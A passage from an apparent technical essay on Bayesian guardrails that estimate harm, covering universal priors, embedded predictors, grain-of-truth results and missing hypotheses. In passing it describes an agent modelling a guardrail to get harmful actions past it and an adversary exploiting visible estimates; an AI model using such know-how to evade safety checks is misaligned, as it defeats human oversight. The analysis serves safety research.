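The posterior average largely ignores such improbable programs, but it too can depend on description length when the data cannot distinguish between hypotheses. A universal class contains both C and E, the harmless fault with the same anomaly rate, and their posterior ratio always equals their prior ratio. If C's description is 10 bits longer than E's, the harm estimate approaches 0.0019 and the guardrail lets the device run. If it is 5 bits longer, the estimate approaches 0.028 and the guardrail stops the device. Changing the universal programming language can change the difference in length by more than 5 bits, so the choice of language could determine whether the device runs. In the 10-bit case, the estimator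 is wrong even though the truth is in its class, its inference is exact and it has unlimited readings.

### No computer can apply the whole prior

Exact inference with Solomonoff's prior is impossible on any computer because it requires knowing which programs eventually produce the observed data, and no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. An approximation can run more programs for longer, but there is no way to calculate how much probability it is still missing.

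Every predictor a computer can run fails on some computable process. For any such predictor, a slightly longer program can run it and always output the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least 0.69 nats on every bit, so its total loss grows without limit. Exact inference with a positive prior on that longer program would keep the total loss bounded. Every predictor a computer can run therefore does worse than the universal prior on some sequence. This sequence is contrived, but an adversary who could see a guardrail's estimates might produce something similar.

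The developers therefore have to use an approximation, usually a learned sampler, which must find the right hypothesis in a far larger class. Gloeckler, Manzano-Patrón and colleagues (2026) tested how such inference scales in *Scalable Simulation-Based Model Inference with Test-Time Complexity Control*. Their network, PRISM, infers which components of a formula, such as logarithms and square roots, produced a set of noisy observations. Each combination of components is a hypothesis, and the largest test allowed about $10^{30}$ of them.

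Training lasted 24 hours at each size. Prediction error stayed close to the minimum set by the noise up to about a billion combinations, then rose. This rise was expected because training covered only a small part of the class. Predictions were still well calibrated at large sizes under simulation-based calibration, but by another measure the network's output was further from the Bayesian posterior at the largest. Bigger networks reduced this problem.

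Encouragingly, the network had some success with combinations it had never seen, probably in part because it could learn about each component from many other combinations that share it. It would not have this advantage with a hazard hypothesis that needs an unfamiliar component.

PRISM also lets users change the preference for simple hypotheses after training. In one example, simple and complex formulas both fitted the data in the observed range, but outside that range the complex formulas' predictions deviated and became more uncertain. The preference for simplicity therefore mattered most where there were no data, as it does for a harm that has never occurred.

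### A predictor inside the world it models

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded reasoner, one that is part of the world, is smaller than the world and so cannot store an accurate and detailed model of all of it. More computing power would not remove this difficulty. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes the same situation by treating the environment as a computation that also simulates the agent.

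However, a description can be much shorter than what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an embedded agent might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. The true hypothesis would then be in the class, but nobody could calculate its likelihood. Bengio's post gives a practical example from quantum physics. The laws are compact, but exact calculations are infeasible for more than a few atoms, so chemists use approximations.

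Uncertainty about the consequences of one's own beliefs is called logical uncertainty. Bayes' rule does not allow for it, because updating on a reading requires the probability that each hypothesis gives to that reading. In mathematics, provably no computable set of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, so a computable prior over mathematical statements contains no correct hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant report that beliefs then swing wildly as the reasoner learns more true theorems. LawZero's language includes mathematics, and Bengio and colleagues accept that their Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent distribution.

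Predictions can also change what they predict. Suppose a device has a 0.9 probability of causing harm, and engineers repair it only if the published estimate of that probability is above 0.01. The repair lowers the probability to 0.001. No published estimate can then be correct, because any estimate above 0.01 is too high and any other estimate is far too low.

The 2026 design treats a published prediction as an intervention on the world and looks for a value that remains correct after publication. The paper acknowledges that there may be several such values or none. If none exists, the system can choose a value that comes closest. For the device, that is just above 0.01, so the engineers would repair it. This rule deals with the effect of publishing an estimate, but it does not help the Predictor represent a world larger than itself.

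### When the world contains other predictors

An agent trying to get harmful actions past a guardrail may model the guardrail while the guardrail models the agent. In game theory, a player's prior has a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategies the other players actually use. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains why priors over large classes of strategies usually lack a grain of truth.

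Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each strategy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and then defects for ever. The best response to any mixture of these strategies is also in the class, so both players can have a grain of truth. If the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response may lie outside it, and the larger class may then fail to contain the players' own behaviour.

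Solomonoff's prior also leaves out some hypotheses. AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using this prior, considers only computable environments but is not itself computable. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AIXI is harder to compute than the environments in its hypothesis class. If two AIXI agents interact, each is therefore outside the other's hypothesis class.

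Leike and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query about the behaviour of programs, including those that query the oracle. A program can query whether another program, or the program itself, will output 1 with probability above some number $p$. The oracle's answer is correct unless the probability equals $p$, when it may be random. For instance, a program could query which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. This creates no contradiction, because the oracle answers at random and each output has probability one half. With such an oracle, one class can contain all computable strategies and the best responses to them.

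*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. Each hypothesis is a whole universe that includes the agent, and the hypothesis class covers all computable universes while keeping a grain of truth. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) also constructs an agent with consistent beliefs about its own behaviour.

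A predictor's hypotheses can consistently describe a world that contains the predictor, but only with an oracle that no computer can fully implement. Leike and colleagues prove that a computer can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, though without being able to determine how close the approximation is. An estimator built this way would still have to handle approximation errors.

A grain of truth does not guarantee good decisions either. Leike and colleagues point out that if one wrong action can cause permanent loss, a Bayesian agent may avoid actions it believes are dangerous and never discover that some are safe. A guardrail could likewise keep overestimating harm, because the actions it blocks produce no outcomes that would correct its estimates.

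### Sentences that do not yet work as hypotheses

An engineer who has never heard of C can easily write something true in natural language, such as "Something else is wrong with the device, and it may be dangerous." But this sentence gives no anomaly rate, so the estimator cannot calculate how well it fits the readings.

The developers could supply the missing numbers. Suppose they treat every anomaly rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely under the engineer's sentence, set its probability of harm at 0.5 and give it a prior of 0.02, with the rest split between A and B. Its likelihood for a particular sequence with 30 anomalies in 100 readings is then

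$$\int_0^1 r^{30}(1-r)^{70}\,dr = \frac{1}{101\binom{100}{30}},$$

or −63.26 nats, slightly better than A's −63.90. Its posterior probability rises to 0.07, the harm estimate is 0.037, and the guardrail stops the device. For a harmless device with 20 anomalies, the estimate would be only 0.003.

This catch-all hypothesis turns A's poor fit into a reason for caution. But after 1,000 readings it has almost all the posterior probability, so the harm estimate is about 0.5, the value the developers chose for it. They had to choose a value because the hypothesis is worded only as a claim that the device may be dangerous. If they had chosen 0.005, the guardrail would never have stopped the device.

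A sentence can also lose its ordinary meaning inside the system. In LawZero's design, natural-language statements name the unobserved causes, and the data do not show directly whether those statements are true. Bengio and colleagues expect each statement to keep its ordinary meaning because it has to fit many paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions, and a hidden alternative meaning would make the explanation longer and less coherent. They admit that skill with language does not guarantee the intended meaning, and call for uncertainty or abstention where there is little evidence that a statement has that meaning.

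In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio said that keeping the meanings of statements from drifting could prove a difficult part of the programme. He has arguments that they should not drift, but he could not completely rule it out. He proposed tests that compare how the system uses a statement with how an ordinary language model uses it.

Such tests should work well for common words like "fire" or "poison", which appear in many contexts. They will be weaker for a newly described hazard, because there are few other uses to compare. If the Predictor treated "hazard C is present" as meaning only "an engineer suspects hazard C", it could give the statement a high probability and still predict little harm. The class would then contain the sentence about C but not the hypothesis its author intended.

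### Hypotheses that a language model never writes

Hypotheses missing from the prior and hypotheses missed by the sampler are harder to tell apart when the hypothesis class is universal. Suppose a language model proposes hypotheses and the estimator scores them with a prior based on description length. The description-length formula defines a nominal prior over every hypothesis that anyone could write. The effective prior covers only the hypotheses that the system actually writes and scores. If the language model would write hypothesis C once in $10^{12}$ attempts, C is in the nominal prior but outside the effective one for any realistic number of attempts.

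LawZero's design has a similar gap. Its causal models can have any length, but the Predictor answers only queries of limited length, so some hypotheses in the class are too long to put to the Predictor in full.

The developers can find out which repair they need by writing C themselves and giving it to the estimator:

| Result when someone supplies C | What is wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| C gets a correct, substantial score | The system failed to propose C | Broader search, other sources of hypotheses |
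| C gets a prior of zero | The model excludes C | A new prior |
| C gets a very small positive prior | The data have not yet overcome the prior | More readings, or a better-justified prior |
| The estimator cannot calculate a score | C lacks a usable likelihood | A simulator, measurements or explicit assumptions |

In the first row, the remedies for mode loss apply, such as training on hypotheses from outside the sampler.

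The diagnosis changes if the developers use the language model's own probability of writing a hypothesis as the prior. C's prior is then $10^{-12}$, and even with exact inference C would need about 960 readings to become as probable as A. A better sampler would still give C a low posterior after 100 readings.

Developers who do not know about C cannot supply it, so they need sources that do not share the language model's gaps. If they use the same model to generate the hypotheses for simulation-based calibration, C will be missing from the test too, and the sampler will pass it. Other language models may help, but if they were trained on similar text, they may miss the same hazards. Accident reports and engineers with experience of similar devices are more independent.

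Bengio hopes that an AI able to read the scientific literature could come with an approximate guarantee that it misses no plausible theory humans have already proposed. This would be a large improvement for familiar hazards, because developers could check the sampler against a list of those theories. It would help less if a capable agent invented a new technology, because that technology's hazards may not appear in any document.

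### Working without a true hypothesis

The developers could also stop requiring that some hypothesis describe the whole process correctly. Each hypothesis would then be the set of all probability distributions that satisfy some partial claim about the world. The guardrail would use the highest probability of harm that any distribution in the set gives. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning based on such sets, in which an agent plans for the worst case within them.

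Suppose engineers know that the device can cause harm only by overheating, and that its thermal cutoff fails with probability at most 0.005. They can put every process consistent with these two facts into one set. The highest probability of harm in the set is 0.005, so the guardrail can let the device run without anyone identifying the fault or giving the exact anomaly rate. This resembles the 2024 paper's suggestion to derive harm bounds from partial explanations.

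The partial claim still has to be true. If hazard C releases a toxic gas without heating the device, the set leaves out the real process and 0.005 is far too low. Without the claim about overheating, the set would allow any probability of harm up to 1, and readings of anomalies could not narrow that range. The guardrail would then block the device even if the fault were harmless. The estimator would also have to search each set for its worst-case distribution, and would again underestimate the harm if the search missed it.
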